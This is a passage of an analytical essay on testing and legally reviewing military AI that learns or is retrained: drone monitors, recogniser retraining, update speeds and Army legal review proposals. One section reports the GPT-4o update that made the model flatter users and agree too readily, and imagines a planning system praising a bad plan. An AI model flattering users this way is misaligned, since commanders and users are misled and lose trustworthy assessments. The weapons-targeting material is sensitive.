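At 20 metres per second, with a reaction time of half a second and braking of 5 metres per second squared, the drone needs 10 + 40 = 50 metres to stop. If the monitor applies the brakes whenever the border is 50 metres ahead, the drone stops in time whatever route its learned planner has set, even if the planner rewrites all its weights every second. The monitor does need the drone's position, which is a serious limitation in a war where both sides jam satellite navigation.

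A monitor might have helped the X-15, because a controller that drives the control surfaces back and forth at their top speed is easy to detect. Barshi and colleagues think Adams would probably have prevented the oscillations if he had switched the adaptive controller off. The aircraft had fail-safe monitors, but they didn't stop this failure. Engineers can build a monitor for a condition only if they know to check for it.

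Speed, position, height and remaining ammunition are easy to check because they have definite values that sensors can measure. It is harder to check whether the object in a picture is a truck or an ambulance. A monitor that could do this reliably would itself be a recogniser, probably as complex as the one it was supposed to check, and the drone could use it to choose targets instead.

Simple monitors can still reduce the harm from a wrong identification. They can keep an armed drone inside an area without civilians, limit how many attacks it makes, or rule out objects too small or too cold to be a running truck, though this last check would not rule out an ambulance.

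The approved recogniser could also serve as the monitor. The drone carries both the original weights and the updated ones, and it may attack only if both versions identify a truck. For any given image, learning can then prevent an attack but can never cause one that the approved version would have ruled out. This implements the idea of allowing only more cautious changes, and an engineer can verify the rule in a few lines of code.

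This limit also blocks the improvement the unit probably wanted most. The original recogniser still scores netted trucks below its threshold, so the drone can't attack them, however well the updated version recognises them. Learning can only stop the drone from attacking things it used to mistake for trucks, such as sheds. A looser limit would work better for an unarmed reconnaissance drone. It could report the new detections separately, marked as coming from an untested update, and let an officer look at the picture.

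### What makes a change testable in advance

The cases differ most in how many numbers can change, what limits them, how long the changes last and what tells the system that it has made a mistake:

| System | What changes | Limits | When it starts afresh | What guides the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone with a moving threshold | One number | Fixed range | At power-up, if designed that way | Measured haze |
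| MOSSE tracker | A whole filter | Stops updating when the match is weak | With each new target | How well the frame matches the filter |
| X-15 controller | A few gains | Fixed range | No separate reset; the gains keep readjusting | Oscillation in the controller's own output |
| Neural-Fly | A few coefficients | Engineers can set a range | Whenever engineers choose | Measured acceleration |
| Tent | Tens of thousands of weights | None built in | Never, unless engineers add a reset | The model's own confidence |

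If a system adjusts only a few parameters, testers can try every combination of their values. Three coefficients with ten values each give 1,000 combinations, which a simulator can run in every kind of weather. With 53,000 parameters, even two values each would give too many combinations to test. The number of parameters matters less when they have little influence, so a bound on their total effect, like the 6 newtons in the Neural-Fly example, is even more useful than a small number of parameters.

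Hard limits help only if testers have tried the extremes under all the conditions in which the system might reach them. The limits also have to apply to something that matters. Even if each weight in a recogniser may move only slightly, thousands of small changes can together alter how it classifies an ambulance.

Resetting the system after each sortie prevents errors from accumulating over a campaign. It also lets testers count each simulated sortie as one trial, provided it lasts as long as a real one, since errors can still build up during a long flight.

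A measurable error signal is probably the most important condition, because a system without one can get steadily worse while everything it measures improves. Unlike recognisers, autopilots usually have such a signal. Electronic-warfare systems that learn to jam unfamiliar radars in flight fall in between, since they may detect that a radar has changed its behaviour without being able to tell whether the jamming worked. Even a good signal can fail, as happened when the X-15's electronics saturated, so testers should also cut or falsify the signal and observe how the system responds.

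By these standards, testers can approve a moving threshold, a scheduled autopilot or a well-designed adaptive one together with its adjustments. They can approve many trackers in the same way if they test whole engagements. A recogniser that freely updates its own weights meets none of the conditions by default. Engineers can give it a reset and use a frozen copy to make it more cautious, but they can't supply the missing error signal on board, because someone has to look at the recorded video afterwards and decide what the objects were.

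## Is a system retrained between missions still the system that was reviewed?

A technician who watches a drone's video after a mission can often spot errors that the drone could not detect in flight, such as mistaking a market stall for a truck. Retraining between missions uses the technician's corrections to adjust the recogniser, but it also replaces the weights that testers and lawyers reviewed. Even careful retraining can therefore leave a unit with a system that nobody has formally examined.

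### From Monday's video to Tuesday's drone

The cycle starts with collecting data. Twelve drones that each fly for two hours bring back 24 hours of video, or about 2.6 million frames. Nobody can look at all of them, so a program or technicians pick out clips. A supervisor can see where and when the clips were filmed, but will find it much harder to notice what is missing. If the drones save only the moments when they reported a truck, the collection won't include the netted trucks that scored 0.70, and the unit will retrain its recogniser on vehicles it already recognises.

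Next, people label the clips by drawing a box around each vehicle and naming it. This is the easiest step to supervise, because anyone can open a picture and compare it with its label. If 5% of the labels are wrong, checking 59 at random gives a 95% chance of finding at least one mistake. The check fails if the labellers and the checker share a misconception, for example that everything under a net is a truck. Labelling also takes a lot of work. In Euromaidan Press' *9,000 drones, terabytes a day*, a developer of AI drones for Ukraine's National Guard says that the quality of the data and labels matters far more than the quality of the model.

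During training, the supervisor can see the images, the technicians' settings, and a curve of the falling error. None of this shows what the model has learned from the images. Technicians usually mix old images with the new ones, because training on netted trucks alone could make the recogniser worse at its other tasks.

The supervisor learns most from the test. A good report gives a score for each kind of vehicle and shows the images that the new version got wrong. The test images must not come from the training collection, or the model may have memorised them. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* describes how Avengers, a team in Ukraine's defence ministry, built a separate test set. If a model is supposed to detect a certain Russian tank, the set includes that tank in other colours, hidden in bushes and under an anti-drone net.

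Testers also need to set the reporting threshold again. Two versions of a recogniser may not score on the same scale, so a doubtful shape that got 0.70 from version 4.2 may get 0.82 from version 4.3. If the unit keeps the threshold at 0.80, it may receive many more false reports.

An officer then approves the new version, usually from a summary. The officer can refuse it, which is impossible when a drone updates itself in flight. But the officer has little reason to refuse if the summary contains only an improved average.

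Technicians often compress a new version of a model to fit the drone's chip. Compression can change some of the model's answers, so they should test the compressed version. They can also load version 4.3 on two drones first and leave version 4.2 on the other ten for a day. If the two drones start reporting sheds, the unit can quickly return them to version 4.2.

### How fast armed forces now do this

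The US Navy has one of the longest public records of rapid retraining. Its underwater drones use sonar and cameras to look for mines, and their recognisers need new training when an enemy lays an unfamiliar type. In the fall of 2022, the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), a Pentagon office that buys commercial technology, signed agreements with five companies for tools to modify, track and redeploy these recognisers under a project called AMMO, according to ExecutiveBiz. After an exercise in the fall of 2023 cut update times from six months to a few days, the companies moved on to production contracts. Verdict reported that a Navy manager told DIU the new models had been trained on a wider range of threats.

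One of the five companies, Domino Data Lab, received $16.5 million in April 2025, when the project was already expanding beyond mines, according to Axios' *Domino snags $16.5 million AI deal amid Pentagon software push* (2025). A year later, the Navy awarded Domino a contract for up to $99.7 million while it was clearing Iranian mines from the Strait of Hormuz. Domino's chief operating officer said that drones trained on Russian mines in the Baltic could be ready for Iranian mines in a week instead of a year, according to Navy Times' *US Navy turns to AI firm Domino* (2026).

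These figures come mostly from the seller, and they don't all measure the same thing. In *What the Navy AI and Data Strategy Asks of Defense Programs*, Domino Data Lab says retraining fell from 12 months to 6 days, and deployment to the drones from 6 months to 6 days. If deployment starts only after retraining finishes, the whole update takes 12 days. That is still far faster than before, but it doesn't show how many mines the new version finds. Domino's software also lets the Navy monitor models in the field and send out corrections, which may matter more than a few days' difference in speed, because a ship can hit a mine that the recogniser missed.

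Updates were even faster on the X-62A, a modified F-16 test aircraft that can imitate other aircraft. Between 1 and 16 December 2022, AI agents (programs trained to fly, not language models) flew it on 12 test flights against simulated opponents. Engineers switched from one team's software to another's in minutes. According to the Air Force Research Laboratory, one team could update its agents with data from a flight and have them fly again within hours.

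The following year, the AI flew practice dogfights against human-piloted F-16s. Kohler (2024), in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*, reports more than 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software over 21 test flights, or almost 5,000 per flight. This number is a poor measure of learning, since training can replace every weight in a network without changing a line of code.

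Engineers could change the X-62A's AI so quickly because safety pilots were on board and could switch it off. An official also credited the aircraft's safety trip system. The engineers therefore had to show that the pilots and the safety system could cope with an unreliable version, rather than that each new version was reliable before it flew. An attack drone that has lost its radio link has no such pilot, so its engineers can't cite the X-62A to justify the same timetable.

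In Ukraine, how often models need retraining depends on what the enemy does. When the Avengers team began in 2022, it trained models on footage from cameras along main roads. Then Russian forces withdrew from the north, their vehicles stopped moving freely along most roads, and those models became much less useful. The team switched to drone footage and to small models for particular tasks, which it found more accurate than one large model. Small models are also quicker to retrain.

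The clearest Ukrainian turnaround time comes from Zvook, a network of microphones that detects drones and missiles by their sound. When a new type of drone appears, CSIS reports, the team needs about a week to record enough training data, then upgrades the stations remotely. Comparable times for strike drones are hard to find, and much of the public information is about access to data instead. According to Ukrainska Pravda's *Over 100 Ukrainian companies train AI on combat data via Brave1 Dataroom* (2026), Ukraine announced Brave1 Dataroom, a secure platform for training and testing military models, in January 2026. More than 100 companies had access by June. Many of them work on interceptor drones, for which the platform offers ordinary and thermal images of aerial targets in different weather, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Over 100 Ukrainian companies are already leveraging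 Brave1 Dataroom*.

Ukraine has also begun to share its data abroad. In March it announced that allies could use its battlefield data to train drone software, according to Reuters' *Ukraine opens battlefield data access to allies' AI models* (2026). On 24 August it signed an agreement with the United Kingdom on access to the Avengers data. Britain might use the data to identify targets, according to Rozouvan's *UK considering using Ukraine's Avengers Labs data for target identification* (2026). If it does, British testers would have to judge labels that Ukrainian teams drew under Ukrainian conditions.

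Access to data doesn't prove that front-line drones receive frequent updates. Few of the firms that Vasankari met in July 2025 said they fed field data back into their models. A month earlier, the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025) described both sides as still racing to develop and deploy AI drones. That has probably changed since, given how many companies now use the data, but the published figures don't show by how much.

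### The Pentagon's 30-day target

The United States has made fast updates official policy. In the AI strategy that the Department of War (2026) issued on 9 January, Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the department to make arrangements with AI companies that let it deploy their latest models within 30 days of public release. He made this a primary criterion for buying models in the future. By comparison, Microsoft took 18 months to make GPT-4 available in its top-secret government cloud, according to Forecast International's *The U.S. DoD's AI Acceleration Strategy* (2026).

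Hegseth also named testing and certification among the "blockers" to rapid fielding. A monthly Barrier Removal Board can now waive requirements that don't come from a statute. Directive 3000.09 is department policy, so the board could conceivably waive some of its testing rules for autonomous weapons, although the public text of the strategy doesn't mention the directive. Hegseth argued that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh "the risks of imperfect alignment". This may be true of an assistant that drafts travel forms, but the strategy sets the same 30 days for software that helps choose targets, where imperfect alignment is much riskier.

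Replacing one commercial language model with another is also a larger change than Monday night's retraining. The unit's technicians chose and labeled the pictures and ran the training themselves. With a commercial model, the company chooses the data and does the training, so department officials can supervise only the testing, approval and loading. The new model may also respond differently to custom instructions and stored notes that users wrote for the old one.

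### A better average with new mistakes

A unit normally adopts version 4.3 because it scores higher than version 4.2. Suppose testers show both versions the same 1,000 vehicles and ask only whether each is a military truck. Version 4.2 gets 900 right and version 4.3 gets 930 right:

| | Version 4.3 right | Version 4.3 wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Version 4.2 right** | 850 | 50 |
| **Version 4.2 wrong** | 80 | 20 |

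If a retrained version corrects 80 old mistakes and makes 50 new ones, a report that gives only the totals will show 30 fewer mistakes. The approving officer would have no reason to ask about the new mistakes, even if a dozen of them involve ambulances.

In *Positive-Congruent Training* (2021), Yan, Xiong and colleagues called such cases negative flips. They reduced the number of flips by giving extra weight during training to examples that the old model had got right. This encourages the new model to copy the old one where it was correct and leaves it free to differ elsewhere. The new mistakes that remain may still be harmful.

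New mistakes can do more damage than old ones because people have learned to work around the old ones. *Updates in Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) showed that a more accurate model can make the person and the model perform worse together. An operator who knows that version 4.2 confuses trucks with haystacks will double-check reports from hayfields. If version 4.3 confuses trucks with bus shelters instead, the operator will for a while keep double-checking reports from hayfields and not those from bus stops.

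Even two models with the same test score can perform differently in the field. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), D'Amour, Heller and colleagues at Google trained models several times with the same data and method, changing only the random numbers that training starts from. The models did about equally well on ordinary test images. But the models for detecting eye disease differed much more on pictures from a type of camera that was missing from the training data. The training data allowed several ways to get the right answers, and which one each model learned depended on chance.

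An unchanged score on the old test images is weaker evidence than it looks that a retrained recogniser still performs as it did when reviewed. Version 4.3 could match version 4.2 on all of those images and do far worse in a town that neither was trained or tested on. Testers can look for these differences with stress tests, using images with added fog or from a different camera, for example, but they can only test for conditions they think of.

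Updates to language models have produced similar surprises. In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4. The model correctly identified whether a number was prime 84% of the time in March but only 51% in June. The share of its programs that ran without editing fell from 52% to 10%. Critics pointed out that the second result exaggerates the decline, because the June version often put formatting marks around otherwise usable code. But a formatting change like that could cause trouble for a planning agent. If another program accepts only bare coordinates and the new model adds a heading, the search plan may never reach the drone.

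In *MUSCLE* (2024), Echterhoff and colleagues at Apple studied what happens when developers replace the base model of a fine-tuned system. They trained the old and new base models for the same task in the same way and still found cases that only the old one got right. A special adapter reduced the number of these cases by up to 40%.

In the best-known recent case, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, on 25 April 2025, and the model began to flatter users and agree with them too readily. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. It explained in *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy* that its usual tests and a trial with a small group of users had looked good. Some expert testers had felt that something was slightly off, but none of the tests that decided the release measured flattery. A planning system with the same fault would tell a commander that a bad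 plan was excellent, and the commander might rate the system highly for doing so.

### What it costs to test every version

Under the zero-failure formula, 59 trials without a failure are needed to support 95% reliability at 95% confidence. A unit that retrains every week and tests each version from scratch therefore needs 52 × 59 = 3,068 trials a year. If each live trial takes half an hour, including the time to move the truck, testing takes almost 30 hours a week. For 99% reliability, the unit would need 15,548 trials a year.

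Requiring 59 trials without a failure would also reject many good versions. A recogniser that succeeds 99% of the time has only a 55% chance of passing, so the unit would reject about 23 such versions a year. Bad versions would also have 52 chances a year to pass by luck. To keep the yearly risk of accepting even one version just short of 95% reliability below 5%, testers would need 136 failure-free trials per version, or 7,072 a year.

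Few units could do this. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first led the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, said in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Military AI Will Mean Overhauling Test as Well as Tactics* that the Defense Department was not well prepared to test software that needs continuous updates. He expected updates within "hours and days, not months and years", and wondered whether units in combat should have their own qualified testers. These testers would know the local terrain and the enemy's latest tactics, but would probably have far fewer than 59 live trials.

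Simulation can replace many of them. A computer can generate thousands of trucks overnight in any weather, but their value depends on whether the simulated trucks give the recogniser the same difficulties as real ones. The team behind the X-62A did not take this for granted. An official said it was critical to fly the agents in order to check the difference between the simulator and live flight. Josh Wallin, an analyst at the Center for a New American Security, told the magazine why. Manoeuvres that had excited the developers in simulation made the test pilots switch the AI off when it tried them in a real aircraft. (Kohler reports that the pilots never had to do so during the later dogfights, so the developers seem to have corrected the problem.)

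A few live trials each week can check the simulator. Ten live trials without a failure support a claim of only 74% reliability, but ten a week for a year give testers 520 comparisons between the simulator's predictions and what happened. If the two agree, testers can rely more on simulated results for the next version. This assumes that a simulator that was accurate for the last fifty versions is also accurate for the next one, which becomes doubtful when the enemy starts using a material the simulator doesn't include.

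Technicians can often test a recogniser by replaying recorded video instead of generating it. This regression test takes minutes and shows whether the new version fails at something the old one could do. It works well because the recogniser's output doesn't change what is in the video. But if the drone steers towards whatever it recognises, a different output would have led it to film something else, which the recording doesn't contain.

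Regression tests also become less reliable with repeated use. If technicians train five candidates every week and choose the one with the best score on the same 1,000 images, they will gradually select candidates that score well through luck or because they fit quirks of those images. The score rises even if the recogniser doesn't improve in the field. Technicians can slow this by holding back some images for the final decision and replacing them regularly, which requires more labelling.

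The method that takes the least work is to reuse the results of earlier tests and examine only what changed. As with a small online update, the new version's error rate can rise by no more than the rate at which the two versions disagree. Technicians can measure disagreement on last week's video without labelling it. In the example in the table, the versions disagree on 130 of the 1,000 vehicles, so a person can find all 80 corrections and all 50 new mistakes by looking at 130 pictures instead of 1,000. This check misses the 20 vehicles that both versions got wrong, but those errors existed before the update.

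This method assumes that last week's video resembles next week's, and it helps least with the changes the unit most wanted. Monday's retraining was meant to make the new version classify netted trucks differently from the old one, so earlier results can't show how reliably the new version finds them. A sensible compromise is to run 59 new trials on netted trucks and use replay for everything else. Live testing is then needed only in weeks when the recogniser gets a new skill.

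Once enough versions have been tested, testers can also assess the procedure that produces them. If 50 versions from the same procedure all met the standard, testers can say with 95% confidence that at least 94% of its versions do. But this works only if each update resembles a random draw from the same source, and an enemy may deliberately prevent that, for example by changing camouflage in week 51.

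### Tyres on tanks

In May 2025, lawyers and engineers at a symposium on the future of warfare discussed a case much like the netted trucks. An enemy puts tyres on its tanks, and autonomous weapons no longer recognise the tanks as military objectives. The other side updates its software, perhaps within hours. Andrew McKee and Christina Colclough, two US Army officers, ask in the Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of Autonomous Weapons at the Tactical Edge* when such an update needs a new legal review.

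Besides the department-wide duty to review modified weapons, the Army has its own regulation, Army Regulation 27-53, which normally assigns the review to one office of military lawyers at Army headquarters. McKee and Colclough explain that if soldiers modify a weapon in a way that substantially changes its intended use or anticipated effects, the original legal opinion is no longer valid and that office must review the weapon again.

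The update doesn't change the intended use, since the weapon is still meant to attack tanks, but it may change the anticipated effects, depending on what the recogniser has learned. If most of the new training pictures with tyres also show tanks, the recogniser may have learned to treat a pile of tyres as a sign of a tank. Many farmers weigh down the plastic covers on their animal feed with old tyres, so the update could put farmyards at risk. Nobody would anticipate this from a description of the change, but a tester would find it in an afternoon by including pictures of tyres without tanks.

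McKee and Colclough worry mainly about delay. They call the central office a single point of failure that can't keep up with innovation at the front. If 100 units each retrained one system a week and sent every version for review, the office would receive 5,200 versions a year.

The first of three proposals would have legal advisers in the units do preliminary reviews, with final approval moving up the legal chain as the weapon matured. A brigade's lawyer could start drafting a review while soldiers were still experimenting with the weapon. Lower levels would get more authority to approve weapons during combat operations. The lawyer would then be close to the people who noticed the tyres, though probably not to anyone who could explain the recogniser.

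Their second proposal is to let the commanders and lawyers in charge of a theatre of war handle certain categories of review. Headquarters could approve a base system, and those commanders and lawyers would then check modifications to it. They also want the Army to define a substantial modification more strictly, including when retraining on new enemy tactics requires a new review. The stricter definition is the most promising of the three proposals, because a unit can plan around a rule it knows in advance. It resembles the change plans that American regulators accept for medical devices, except that lawyers would still review each change.

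The third proposal is a faster review board at headquarters that could set priorities, with AI software to sort the requests. This would help with simple cases, but the software could sort requests only by what the forms contain. A form with the entry "retrained to recognise tanks with tyres, intended use unchanged" would look routine. The board would see the risk to farmyards only if the unit had to attach test results comparing the new version's mistakes with the old version's.

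All three proposals would speed up the legal work, but none would produce the test results that the lawyers need. A unit could still have to wait for testers even after the Army had fixed the legal delays.

### Is each version a new weapon?

One reason to treat every retrained version as a new weapon is that the lawyers approved an earlier version based on its test results, and retraining may have changed every weight since then. A strict rule also prevents arguments about whether a change is "substantial". The people in a unit who make that judgement want the update to work and have a strong incentive to call it minor.

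A unit retrains its recogniser to make it different, so a new version is not comparable to a new batch of ammunition, which the factory tries to make the same as every other. Supporters of lighter rules could make that comparison because the factory fires samples from each new batch, but nobody asks lawyers to treat the batch as a new weapon.

The strongest argument against a full review after every retraining is that the lawyers' main questions concern the weapon's basic design. Teaching a recogniser to find tanks under tyres does not change the warhead and will rarely make the weapon inherently indiscriminate. Fifty-two full reviews would therefore produce nearly the same answers. The lawyers also recommend restrictions on use, training and rules of engagement, and a new set of mistakes is most likely to affect these recommendations. A review limited to them could take much less time.

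Delaying an update can also cause harm. While a new version waits for approval, the unit either stops using the weapon or continues with a recogniser that the enemy has learned to deceive. Shanahan warned that AI without regular updates could become worse than having none. The old version may also endanger civilians. If it mistakes a new model of ambulance for a truck and retraining has corrected this, a ten-day review leaves the mistake in place for ten more days. Soldiers under fire may load the update without telling anyone, and then neither testers nor lawyers will know which version is in use.

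These arguments support testing every new version but not repeating the full legal review each time. The tests should compare mistakes one by one and pay special attention to ambulances, civilian vehicles and other protected objects. A new review is necessary if the tests reveal a new kind of danger to civilians, or if the unit adds a type of target, moves the weapon to surroundings the lawyers didn't consider or gives it more freedom to attack without an operator. The old legal opinion can reasonably stand if retraining only restores the weapon's ability to find the same targets in the same places.

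Each updated version has to be compared with the one the lawyers reviewed, as well as with the previous week's. If each of 52 weekly updates changes the system's answer on 1% of vehicles, each may look minor, but the final version could differ from the reviewed one on as many as 52%. Some changes will cancel out or affect the same vehicles, so the actual difference may be, say, 8%. Technicians can measure it by keeping the reviewed version and running it on the same video as the latest one.
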